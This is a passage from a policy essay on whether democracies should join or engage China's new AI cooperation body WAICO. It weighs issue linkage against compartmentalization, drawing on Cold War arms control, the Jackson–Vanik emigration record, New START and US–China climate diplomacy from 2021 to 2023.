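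The benefits also depend on whether the same people can meet elsewhere. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues. A foreign institute that wants to compare tests with Chinese specialists could start there without having to decide whether to recognize WAICO.

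A WAICO group could still reach countries that will use Chinese models but have few specialists. Some leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards, so Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging stricter testing. This is a good reason to offer technical help, particularly because WAICO promotes open-source AI, which developers cannot recall after release.

### Does staying away leave the rules to China?

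Supporters of participation reply that if democracies stay out, China and its partners will write WAICO's standards without them, and companies may then build products to those standards. By the time a democracy objects, a ministry may have spent its budget on systems that are expensive to replace. If democracies took part, their experts could at least point out when a draft standard on "harmful content" treats political dissent like instructions for making a weapon.

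The argument is most convincing for technical standards, where small early choices can last for years, and less convincing for political principles. One new member is unlikely to remove the principle of sovereignty from an organization whose founding agreement already includes it. WAICO also does not appear to have any power to impose rules on nonmembers. If Caster and Guey and colleagues are right that members will take their positions to the UN, democracies can contest those positions there, since they already have seats.

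Britain or Germany could also influence WAICO's standards without joining. They could publish better tests, make them free to use and train officials from Kenya or Indonesia to run them. A member state could then bring those tests into a working group. This would take more money and patience than sending a delegate, but it would not require anyone to recognize the Council.

### China's case: access and development

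Beijing presents WAICO as a response to a need that existing institutions have neglected. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, called it a response to the Global South's call to close the "digital and intelligent divide". The need is real. According to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else.

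Other governments share this priority. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why an organization with little to offer on catastrophic risk could sign up 37 countries in about two weeks. It also means that a narrow agenda based on dangers listed by American and British officials may leave out what a Zambian minister wants most.

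American policy has strengthened China's case. On 12 June 2026, Washington applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended access more broadly, according to Financial Express. The controls ended on 30 June, two weeks before the WAICO signing. A hospital abroad that had planned a service around Fable 5 would have learned that a foreign government could cut off access without warning, a risk it would avoid by running an open model on its own computers.

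At the conference, Xi called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The phrase appeals to governments that want access to AI, but it is also an argument against the controls that limit China's supply of chips. A democracy that fully endorsed WAICO's case for development could end up supporting Beijing in the dispute over those controls.

China's offers are small relative to the problem. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. If all the places went to WAICO's other 36 members, each would get about 28 a year. He also promised cooperation centres with regional groups and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Blablová suspects that WAICO is mostly a "container" for work that China already does with individual countries. Even so, a working warning system would help a country that floods every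 year, and would give its government a practical reason to value WAICO that has nothing to do with how China treats dissidents.

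## Arms control with the Soviet Union: linkage and compartmentalization

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for more than twenty years while they armed opposite sides in wars and argued about whether Soviet citizens could emigrate. Nixon tied arms talks to Soviet conduct abroad, Congress tied trade to emigration, and Reagan raised human rights alongside arms control without making progress on one a condition for progress on the other. This history is some of the best evidence on whether a democracy can bargain with an authoritarian rival over a shared danger while setting their other disputes aside.

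### The arithmetic of linkage

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known proposals for linkage came from governments trying to use their strength on one issue to get their way on another. They also saw the possibility of mutual gain as a reason to link issues. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding an issue can create or widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also shrink or eliminate that range.

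Suppose A is a democracy and B is an authoritarian state. An arms deal is worth 5 points to each. A also wants B to release its political prisoners, which would be worth 2 points to A but −8 to B, because B's rulers think the prisoners threaten their hold on power.

| What A proposes | A's gain if both sign | B's gain if both sign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arms deal alone | 5 | 5 | B signs |
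| The deal tied to the prisoners | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 − 8 = −3 | B refuses and both get 0 |
| The same package, if B values the deal at 10 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 10 − 8 = 2 | B signs |

In the second row, A loses the 5 points it could have had, and the prisoners stay in jail anyway. In the third row, linkage works because B wants the arms deal enough to release the prisoners in exchange.

A therefore needs to know how much B wants the deal, and usually it can only guess. Suppose A can make one offer and thinks B values the deal at 10 with probability *p*. Linkage then gives A 7*p* on average, while the arms deal alone gives it 5 for certain, so linkage is better for A only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A's threat to walk away also has to be believable. B can see that A would lose 5 by doing so, and may refuse and wait for A to drop the demand.

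The same arithmetic applies when B adds demands. If B insists that A stop arming a small ally, a concession worth 2 to B but a loss of 8 to A, A refuses and B loses the 5 it would have gained from the deal.

The friendlier kind of linkage, in which the two sides trade concessions, requires different payoffs. Suppose inspections of B's weapons benefit A by 8 and harm B by 3, while access to A's technology benefits B by 8 and harms A by 3. Neither side would make its concession for nothing, but a trade leaves each 5 better off. People who favour trading AI chips for Chinese safety measures are in effect claiming that the payoffs look like this. Their opponents think supplying the chips would harm the United States by far more than 3.

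The calculation gives the prisoners no score of their own. They count only through the 2 points that A's government assigns to their release, so a critic who thinks 2 is far too low can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion. The calculation also omits the effort of bargaining. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the early theorists expected linkage to make a deal harder to reach.

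### Nixon, Vietnam and the Moscow summit

Nixon explained his version of linkage in a letter to his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, on 4 February 1969, two weeks after taking office (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). He wrote that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". He feared that Moscow would use arms talks to relieve the pressure on itself while it behaved as it liked elsewhere. His examples were Hungary, where disarmament talks followed the Soviet invasion within nine months, and Czechoslovakia, which Soviet troops invaded while President Johnson was exploring a summit.

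Johnson's administration had tried to keep conflicts elsewhere from affecting agreements with the Soviet Union, an approach called compartmentalization. Nixon thought this might work for cultural or scientific exchanges but not for what he called the crucial issues of the day. He might have accepted it for a modest exchange on testing AI models.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. He said it was easy to think of many incidents in the previous 20 years in which political conflict had increased the danger of war, but hard to think of one in which the arms balance had. An arms agreement alone could therefore make the conflict safer to pursue without ending it. This is a serious objection to using arms control as a substitute for diplomacy. It applies less to loss of control over AI, because a system can escape its operators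 even when relations between governments are calm.

Nixon's linkage was less strict than its reputation suggests. When the press reported that he had made political progress a condition of arms talks, he told congressional leaders that progress in one was not "a condition" of progress in the other, but that he wanted progress in both at the same time. The political issues he had in mind were Vietnam and the Middle East, not the treatment of Soviet citizens.

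Moscow soon used linkage too. According to the State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), Nixon told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in February 1969 that a summit would depend on progress on other issues. By the spring of 1970, Nixon's invasion of Cambodia had hurt his popularity, and he wanted a summit for his own purposes. Dobrynin stalled and raised conditions, and Kissinger later wrote that the Soviets "were playing our game of 1969".

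Nixon refused their terms. The deadlock ended in the summer of 1971, after Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing and arranged for Nixon to visit China before Moscow. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, invited Nixon to Moscow within weeks. Kissinger, one of his aides and a Soviet defector all agreed that the opening to China had made the Soviets act sooner. In terms of the example, Nixon had made the deal more valuable to B, which worked better than repeating the demand.

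The main test of linkage came in the spring of 1972, when North Vietnam launched an offensive with Soviet weapons. Kissinger went to Moscow on 20 April with orders to discuss nothing else if the talks on Vietnam went badly. They did, but he discussed arms control anyway. He came away thinking "we could go quite some distance before the Soviets would jeopardize the summit", according to the memoir extracts in Time's *White House Years*.

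Nixon was more willing to lose the summit. According to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018), he wrote to Kissinger that he would cancel it unless the situation in Vietnam improved by 15 May or Moscow committed itself to a joint effort to end the war. This was linkage in the strict sense. John Connally, the treasury secretary, talked him out of it by pointing out that whoever cancelled would get the blame. On 8 May Nixon instead announced that he would resume bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong and mine Haiphong's harbour, and left Moscow to decide whether to cancel the summit.

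Moscow kept the summit, though accounts differ on how close it came to cancelling. Arkady Shevchenko, who helped prepare the meeting for the Soviet foreign ministry and later defected, wrote that the leaders never seriously considered it. American intelligence analysts saw signs of a real argument. In the CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972), written while Nixon was still in Moscow, they pointed out that:

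- a senior Soviet official had put off a trip abroad;
- the Soviet ambassador in Bonn had blamed "confusion in Moscow" for a mistake over a treaty with West Germany;
- the press had carried no commentary on the summit for a month, until 15 May.

The analysts concluded that Brezhnev settled the matter at about that date and then demoted Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian party leader, who opposed détente. Outsiders who piece together travel plans and newspaper articles can mistake caution for a fight. But Shevchenko was not in the Politburo either, and he may have remembered the decision as easy partly because of how it turned out. Summit preparations never stopped, which is consistent with both accounts.

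Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim freeze on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I. Unilateral statements recorded some of the points on which they differed. Both governments compartmentalized, signing the agreements while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally that Moscow was arming. Linkage had not secured Soviet help in Vietnam, and Nixon got the arms deal only because he did not carry out his threat.

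Brezhnev also got some recognition. The leaders signed the Basic Principles of relations, which the Soviets saw as American acceptance of their full equality as a superpower. Nixon had not told his secretary of state about the document, and Brezhnev arranged for the draft to surface in a way that would spare Nixon embarrassment. China's insistence on the word "respect" in 2026 is a similar request, and it too came in the same set of results as agreement on a shared danger.

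### Jackson–Vanik and the emigration figures

Congress made a much stricter link, this time to the human right to emigrate. In August 1972 the Soviet government introduced a "diploma tax", which required Jews who wanted to emigrate to repay the cost of their university education. For some this came to more than ten years' salary, according to The Forward. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the 1974 Trade Act. It cut off US government export credits and guarantees to countries that denied their citizens the right to emigrate or charged them high exit fees, according to CSCE's *Religious Persecution in USSR* (1985), a hearing record. The president and Congress could waive the penalty from year to year if they found a significant change in policy.

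The yearly figures for Jewish emigration show why people still argue about the results.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 982 | |
| 1971 | 12,687 | Moscow starts to let larger numbers join relatives abroad |
| 1972 | about 32,000 | Moscow summit; diploma tax |
| 1973 | 34,733 | Brezhnev visits the United States |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Ford and Brezhnev meet in Vladivostok |
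| 1975 | 13,789 | The amendment becomes law in January |
| 1976 | more than in 1975 | |
| 1977 | 16,736 | Carter takes office |
| 1978 | over 29,000 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | SALT II in June; invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | under 22,000 | |
| 1984 | under 1,000 | |
| 1985 | 1,140 | Gorbachev takes power |
| 1986 | 914 | Reykjavik summit |
| 1990 | nearly 182,000 | |

The emigration counts are not fully comparable, but the differences are much too small to explain the swings. The 1970 to 1972 figures, from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) news service's *Soviet Aliya Figures*, cover only arrivals in Israel. The 1974 and 1975 figures come from the Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights*. By 1979, two-thirds of those who reached Vienna with Israeli visas were choosing to settle elsewhere, according to JTA's *Jewish Emigration from the Soviet Union Sets New Record in 1979*.

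JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* presents the case of the amendment's supporters, who say it led to the release of many tens of thousands of people by showing Moscow that America was serious about free emigration. The rise in emigration from 1976 to 1979 fits their claim. But emigration had already grown more than thirtyfold between 1970 and 1972, before the amendment became law, and it fell by about 60% between 1973 and 1975, as the amendment went through Congress and took effect.

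A critic can read that drop as Moscow's retaliation, but must then explain why the number of emigrants nearly quadrupled over the next four years with the same law in force. Another common explanation is that emigration rose when relations between the two governments were good and fell when they were bad. This fits the early 1970s and the collapse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but it fits poorly with the late 1970s, when relations were getting worse and more people were leaving every year.

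Even the link between the drop in Jewish emigration and the invasion of Afghanistan is uncertain. According to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American advocacy group, concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in the summer of 1979, months before the invasion, to reduce departures. The group inferred this from statistics and trends, so the date is a good guess at best.

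None of these explanations fits every year. Most plausibly, Soviet leaders let people emigrate when they wanted something from Washington, and the amendment was one consideration among several. Emigration suited this kind of bargaining because Moscow could raise or lower the number month by month, whereas a demand for a free press would have been harder to meet gradually. But putting the demand into a public law probably made it harder for Soviet leaders to meet, since any concession would look like obedience.

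The totals also leave out people who applied and were refused. The activist's history in the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* reports that the number of refuseniks, the Jews whom the authorities would not let leave, grew along with the number of exit visas. Moscow could raise the figure that Congress was watching and still punish those it kept as a warning to others.

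### Carter, Sakharov and SALT II

Jackson–Vanik tied trade to emigration but did not apply to arms control. In November 1974, while the trade bill was before Congress, Ford and Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok on equal ceilings for a second treaty, SALT II. Brezhnev gave up his demand to count American weapons based in Western Europe. The talks then stalled over whether to count Soviet Backfire bombers and American cruise missiles, which were military questions unrelated to human rights.

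In February 1977 Carter wrote a letter of support to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had become the Soviet Union's best-known dissident. In March his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, went to Moscow to propose cuts well below the Vladivostok ceilings, and Brezhnev turned them down. Both the letter and the proposal departed from earlier US policy, and either could explain the refusal.

Carter's proposal for deep cuts was probably a bigger obstacle to agreement than his letter to Sakharov. Brezhnev had made concessions at Vladivostok to get an agreed ceiling, and Carter was asking him to start again. Carter kept his human rights policy, yet he and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979 on the basis of the Vladivostok accord. If the letter had been the main obstacle, returning to the old ceilings should not have been enough to secure a treaty. The letter may still have made Brezhnev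 less patient with a proposal he already disliked.

Carter then applied Nixon's kind of linkage to SALT II. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, he asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never approved it. Both governments still largely kept to its limits until 1986, including five years under Reagan, who had attacked the treaty as a candidate.

Linking the treaty to Afghanistan thus kept it from taking legal force but weakened its practical effect much less. The limits lasted because each government knew that if it broke them, the other would be free to do the same. This did not require goodwill, but each side had to be able to monitor the other's missiles. A promise to test AI models carefully would be much harder to monitor.

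### Reagan and Shultz: asking without conditions

Reagan and George Shultz, his secretary of state from 1982, put human rights on the same agenda as arms control, regional conflicts and bilateral matters. Soviet ministers who came to discuss missiles also heard about particular prisoners and families waiting for visas. The Americans could cite the Helsinki Final Act, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1975. But Reagan did not make an arms agreement conditional on Moscow releasing anyone.

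In the example, A would follow this parallel agenda by signing the arms deal for its 5 points while continuing to ask for the prisoners. Unlike under linkage, B could refuse without losing the deal, but it would have to keep hearing the request and explaining its refusal, which it could avoid if A stayed silent. A would get the extra 2 points only if agreeing became less harmful to B, perhaps because B had a new leader or had grown tired of the embarrassment.

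Arms talks broke down more than once under Reagan, but not over human rights. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles because NATO was deploying new ones in Western Europe, and negotiations resumed only in 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev discussed getting rid of nuclear weapons altogether. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that they could not agree on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's proposed missile shield. Gorbachev had made limits on SDI a condition of the whole package. Early in 1987 he dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles, an example of Sebenius's subtraction, and in December the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating them.

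Progress on human rights was slower. In 1986, the year after Reagan and Gorbachev first met, only 914 Jews were allowed to leave the Soviet Union. According to JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*, Moscow had made gestures in famous cases, such as that of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, while repeatedly turning down long-term refuseniks. According to the Jewish Women's Archive, more than 250,000 people marched in Washington when Gorbachev visited in 1987, the Soviet government agreed in Vienna in 1989 to end all restrictions on emigration, and nearly 182,000 Jews left in 1990.

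Reagan's persistence may have helped, as may the marchers and the Jackson–Vanik law, which was still in force. But Gorbachev was reforming the whole country for his own reasons, and this did more than anything else to make it easier to let people go. The 1980s are therefore good evidence that a democracy can complain about repression and still get an arms treaty, but much weaker evidence that the complaints end the repression, particularly under a leader who has no wish to reform.

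On the public record, the American side of the 2026 AI talks has been closer to silence on human rights than to Reagan's practice of raising them. Nothing in the Soviet case suggests that an agreement required silence. Brezhnev signed SALT II with Carter, who had written to Sakharov, and Gorbachev signed the 1987 INF Treaty with Reagan, who brought up refuseniks.

### New START and the war in Ukraine

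Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the last treaty in this series, in 2010. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed on-site inspections. The treaty stayed in force after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in 2021 the two governments extended it for five years.

Both governments turned to linkage after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Washington broke off strategic stability talks with Moscow. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying he could not allow Americans to inspect Russian nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies were seeking Russia's defeat. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed.

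The suspension also ended the exchange of data, but both sides said they were still observing the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). As with SALT II, the limits outlasted good relations, though this time each government had fewer ways to check whether the other was complying.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump did not accept. He called the treaty a "bad deal" and wanted a new one that included China. Russian officials replied that a new treaty should then cover Britain and France too.

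Sebenius analysed adding parties in the same way as adding issues, and it carries the same risk here. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so a common ceiling would affect the three very differently. The American argument for including China has some force, because a limit that ignores China's build-up becomes less useful to Washington every year. But Trump gave up a two-way limit that Russia was offering by holding out for a three-way treaty, much as A in the example gives up 5 points in the hope of 7.

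The demand had produced little by the autumn. On the day the treaty expired, American and Russian officers agreed to restore a high-level military link that had been suspended since 2021, and the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start arms talks quickly. Six months later, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, cited a source who said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in offering anything more. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

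China has also practised linkage. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China held one meeting on nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue, citing American arms for Taiwan. Washington did not give way, and the talks lapsed. An AI incident channel could end the same way after the next arms sale, unless Beijing valued the channel more than the nuclear talks.

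Trump, Xi and Putin met as a group for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the same day that Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits on weapons and no timetable. They also repeated the line that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty had affirmed it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the words do not commit anyone to much.

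There were slight signs of movement. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said beforehand that the world needed more than "diplomatic theater and photo opportunities". He thought the meeting could at best start a longer process.

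The joint statement went beyond nuclear danger. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, the leaders declared that the International Criminal Court and similar institutions "must not abuse their jurisdiction" and stressed state consent and immunity for officials. The court has an outstanding arrest warrant for Putin, and Trump has imposed sanctions on its officials.

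Critics of Jackson–Vanik worried that a democracy would spoil a security agreement by adding human rights to it. In Shenzhen the addition, a passage on the court, went the other way. All three leaders wanted it, so none had to concede anything and it could not threaten the agreement. People who might object, such as Ukrainians hoping to see Putin on trial, had no vote on the text. Keeping values out of the nuclear statement would have meant leaving the passage out.

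## US–China climate cooperation, 2021 to 2023

Before they negotiated over AI, the United States and China spent three years trying to cooperate on climate change while they disagreed on almost everything else. This is the closest precedent for a narrow AI agenda because it involved the same two governments and a danger that neither could remove alone. American officials also openly said they wanted to keep climate separate from other disputes. China rejected this separation from the start but kept signing joint texts.

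### The oasis and the desert

On 27 January 2021, a week after Joe Biden took office, his climate envoy, John Kerry, told a briefing that climate was a "critical standalone issue" and that it was urgent to find a way to "compartmentalize" (The White House, 2021). He reasoned that China produced 30% of the world's emissions and the United States about 15%, so Americans could cut theirs to zero and still have the problem. He promised that other disputes with China would "never be traded" for progress on climate, and named intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea as examples, but not human rights.

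Kerry's promise that Washington would not make concessions on other issues to get a climate deal could not stop Beijing from asking for them. The next day, China rejected the idea of treating climate separately, as The China Project's *Beijing rejects idea of climate as ‘standalone issue’ in U.S.-China relations* (2021) reported. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China was ready to cooperate on climate. But he added that, unlike greenhouse flowers in winter, cooperation in particular areas could not flourish while the wider relationship was bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kerry bets on setting aside confrontation with China to combat climate change*. By March, Kerry conceded to S&P Global that "perhaps not all of it" could be reconciled.

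In July 2021, Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told members of Congress that climate and human rights were things "we can separate out", according to CNN's *The US and China can't get along* (2021). The best-known version of China's answer came on 1 September, while Kerry was in Tianjin for talks. Foreign minister Wang Yi told him by video that the Americans hoped climate could be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too. Wang also said the next move was up to the United States and asked Washington to stop treating China as a threat, the state broadcaster CGTN (2021) reported. The Tianjin talks produced no joint statement, unlike Kerry's visit to Shanghai in April.

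### Why the less eager side can refuse

Keeping an issue separate requires both governments to agree, because either can link it to something else. The side that wants the deal less can do this more easily, since it loses less if the talks fail. Kerry had called climate change existential and said failure was "not an option", which made it hard for him to threaten to walk out. Beijing could therefore ask for concessions. Dou (2021) reported in the Washington Post that it pushed for the United States to lift sanctions on Chinese solar panel makers in exchange for more cooperation on climate.

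Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, thought this was deliberate. In the Daily Herald's *Advocates fear US weighing climate vs. human rights on China*, she said the Chinese believed that the United States needed their cooperation more than they needed America's, and were using climate as leverage against policies they disliked, including pressure on human rights. The emissions figures Kerry used to argue for separating climate from other issues also weakened his position, because they showed how much he needed from China, the largest emitter.

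Wang may have been complaining about American credibility as much as seeking something in return for cooperation. Li Shuo of Greenpeace China told CNN that China's grievance was that the United States did too little at home and wanted to blame Beijing. According to the same report, many in Beijing cited Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and the climate legislation the Obama administration had promised but never delivered. China also had its own reasons to care about the climate, since floods in Zhengzhou had killed people in subway trains and road tunnels that July.

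China did not get what it asked for, but it still signed a climate declaration with the United States in late 2021. The declaration came after Washington formed a security alliance with Britain and Australia in September that would help equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and before Congress widened the restrictions on goods from Xinjiang in December.

### What the texts committed anyone to

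U.S. climate envoy John Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, released the first joint text after meeting in Shanghai in April 2021. The *U.S.-China Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (U.S. Department of State, 2021) committed their countries to cooperate with each other and with others. The second text, the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (reproduced by The World and Japan, 2021), came out on 10 November 2021, during the UN climate summit in Glasgow. It mostly describes what the two sides "intend" to do. The third, the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023), followed two years later, after talks at Sunnylands, an estate in California.

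| Subject | Glasgow, 2021 | Sunnylands, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint working group | Both intend to set one up | Both decide to put it into operation |
| Methane | China intends to write a national plan | Both will carry out their national plans and start technical cooperation at once |
| Coal and electricity | China will phase down coal use in its 15th Five-Year Plan; the US cites its goal of carbon-free power by 2035 | Both intend to speed up renewables so that they replace some fossil generation |
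| Carbon capture | Both intend to cooperate | Both aim for at least five large projects each by 2030 |
| Emissions targets for 2035 | Both intend to announce them in 2025 | Both countries' targets will cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases |

China's promise on coal was the firmest one made at Glasgow, but *The US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s*, an assessment by the climate think tank E3G, found no new commitments on coal in the text. Neither agreement penalizes missed targets or lets one country inspect the other's emissions, though the working group was supposed to evaluate how well both sides were carrying out what they had agreed.

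Sunnylands was still a modest advance. At Glasgow, China had only intended to write a methane plan, and two years later both governments spoke of implementing their plans. The promise that the 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases is also specific enough for an outsider to check by reading the targets. The working group is less encouraging because the governments took two years to go from announcing it to deciding to start work. The AI incident channel announced in September 2026 is now at the announcement stage.

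Neither the Glasgow declaration nor the Sunnylands statement mentions human rights or forced labour. But both include one kind of supply-chain rule, a promise by the two governments to enforce their laws against illegal imports in order to protect forests. The governments could have made a similar promise about solar panels, and presumably didn't for political reasons.

### Suspension over Taiwan

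In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 5 August China announced eight measures in response, listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, and fighting transnational crime and narcotics. The eighth measure suspended climate talks.

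None of the suspended subjects concerned Taiwan. Most were practical areas in which Washington wanted Chinese help, which made suspending them a useful way to show displeasure. "Suspending" also left Beijing an easier way back than "canceling". The episode showed that Kerry's plan was also vulnerable to people on his own side whom he could not control. Pelosi belonged to a separate branch of government, so Biden had no power to keep any promise to Beijing about her travel.

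The talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022, a little over three months after China had stopped them. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (The American Presidency Project, 2022) said the two leaders agreed to let senior officials "deepen constructive efforts" on climate and other shared problems. It did not mention the suspension, but E&E News' *U.S. and China revive stalled climate discussions* reported the agreement as a restart.

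Biden seems to have secured the resumption of climate talks without staying silent on human rights. According to his own government's readout, at the same meeting he raised Xinjiang, Tibet, Hong Kong and human rights more broadly, and objected to China's "coercive" actions towards Taiwan. The Chinese readout had a different emphasis (S&P Global, 2022). Still, the US account is good evidence that an American president could bring up repression and restart climate talks on the same day.

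### Forced labour in the solar supply chain

Solar panels were the biggest obstacle to separating climate from human rights. Xinjiang, where China has reportedly interned more than a million members of ethnic minorities, made nearly half the world's polysilicon, the raw material for most panels. American officials and rights groups said the industry relied partly on the forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, but China denied it.

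At a hearing in May 2021, Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Kerry that he could try to compartmentalize climate and human rights, but that the two were "intertwined" because the solar panels meant to cut American emissions came from Xinjiang. Kerry replied that McCaul was "absolutely correct" and that forced labour was a problem, according to the committee's *McCaul Warns Kerry CCP Human Rights Abuses Cannot be Compartmentalized*. He added that the administration was considering sanctions, which Knickmeyer (2021) also reported in *John Kerry says U.S. is weighing sanctions on China solar*. In June the customs service banned imports from Hoshine Silicon, a Chinese supplier.

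Kerry sounded less concerned in the autumn. Asked in September about trade-offs between climate and human rights, he said that life was "always full of tough choices". In Glasgow on 10 November, a reporter asked whether he had raised forced labour in Xinjiang with the Chinese. The Western Journal's *John Kerry Confronted About China Using Slave Labor to Produce Solar Panels* quotes him as saying that the Americans had "articulated" their differences, "but that's not my lane here", and that his job was "to be the climate guy". Fox News' *Kerry criticized for response to question about forced labor in China* describes the same press conference, but The Dispatch's *How the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Became Law* (2022) places the remark at the hearing in May.

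One reasonable defence of the remark is that a climate envoy can leave human rights to other officials, as long as those officials are pursuing them. But Kerry's critics complained that he was also influencing what those officials did.

### Did climate diplomacy hold up the Act?

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that any product made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence". The Senate passed a version in July 2021 without opposition, but the House did not vote until December, after the Glasgow summit.

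Reports that the administration was behind the delay began in September with an account of a heated debate between Kerry and other officials. Rubio and Smith (2021), two of the bill's Republican sponsors, wrote to Biden about reports that Kerry was lobbying against it. In November, the Washington Free Beacon's *Kerry Lobbying Against Legislation To Ban Import of Chinese Goods* made the same claim, citing unnamed sources. The evidence about Kerry himself is thin. Pelosi said it was "completely not true" that he had asked her to slow the bill. Jim McGovern, the Democrat who introduced it in the House, told The Dispatch that he had never spoken to Kerry about it.

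The evidence about the administration as a whole is better. Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin reported that Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman told Senator Jeff Merkley in October that the administration preferred a "more targeted and deliberative approach". Merkley, a Democrat who sponsored the bill with Rubio, confirmed that he had met "hesitancy" and disagreed with it. The White House told a reporter it was not lobbying against the bill, according to National Review. But congressional aides from both parties named the administration's reluctance and the timing of the climate summit as main reasons for the delay. House Democrats pointed instead to a crowded calendar and differences between the two versions of the bill. Large companies were also lobbying against it.

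Even if the administration did slow the bill, it might have been protecting the supply of cheap solar panels rather than the talks. Pershing reportedly told members of Congress that moving the supply chain out of Xinjiang could take five to ten years, which would have been a reason to hesitate even without talks with Beijing. Merkley, who had a strong record on climate, thought the answer was to make more panels elsewhere. He argued to the administration that human rights should come before climate if one had to take priority.

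There are also signs that diplomacy affected what officials said. The White House statement on Biden's 9 September call with Xi did not mention human rights, and Uyghur advocates noticed. In July, more than 40 progressive groups had urged Biden to stop demonizing China for the sake of climate cooperation (Greve, 2021, *Human rights must not be forgotten amid China's empty climate change promises*). But that spring the administration had called the abuses in Xinjiang genocide. Officials probably toned down their criticism before Glasgow without stopping it.

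In December Rubio held up the annual defence bill to force action on the Act. The House passed its own version by 428 votes to 1 on 8 December, and negotiators merged the two texts over the following weekend. The Senate passed the merged bill on 16 December, according to Axios' *Senate passes Uyghur forced labor bill* (2021), and Biden signed it a week later. Any influence from climate diplomacy therefore delayed the Act by some months but did not stop it. Those months mattered to people in the factories, which is why the final vote did not satisfy advocates.

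### How the incentives differ in AI

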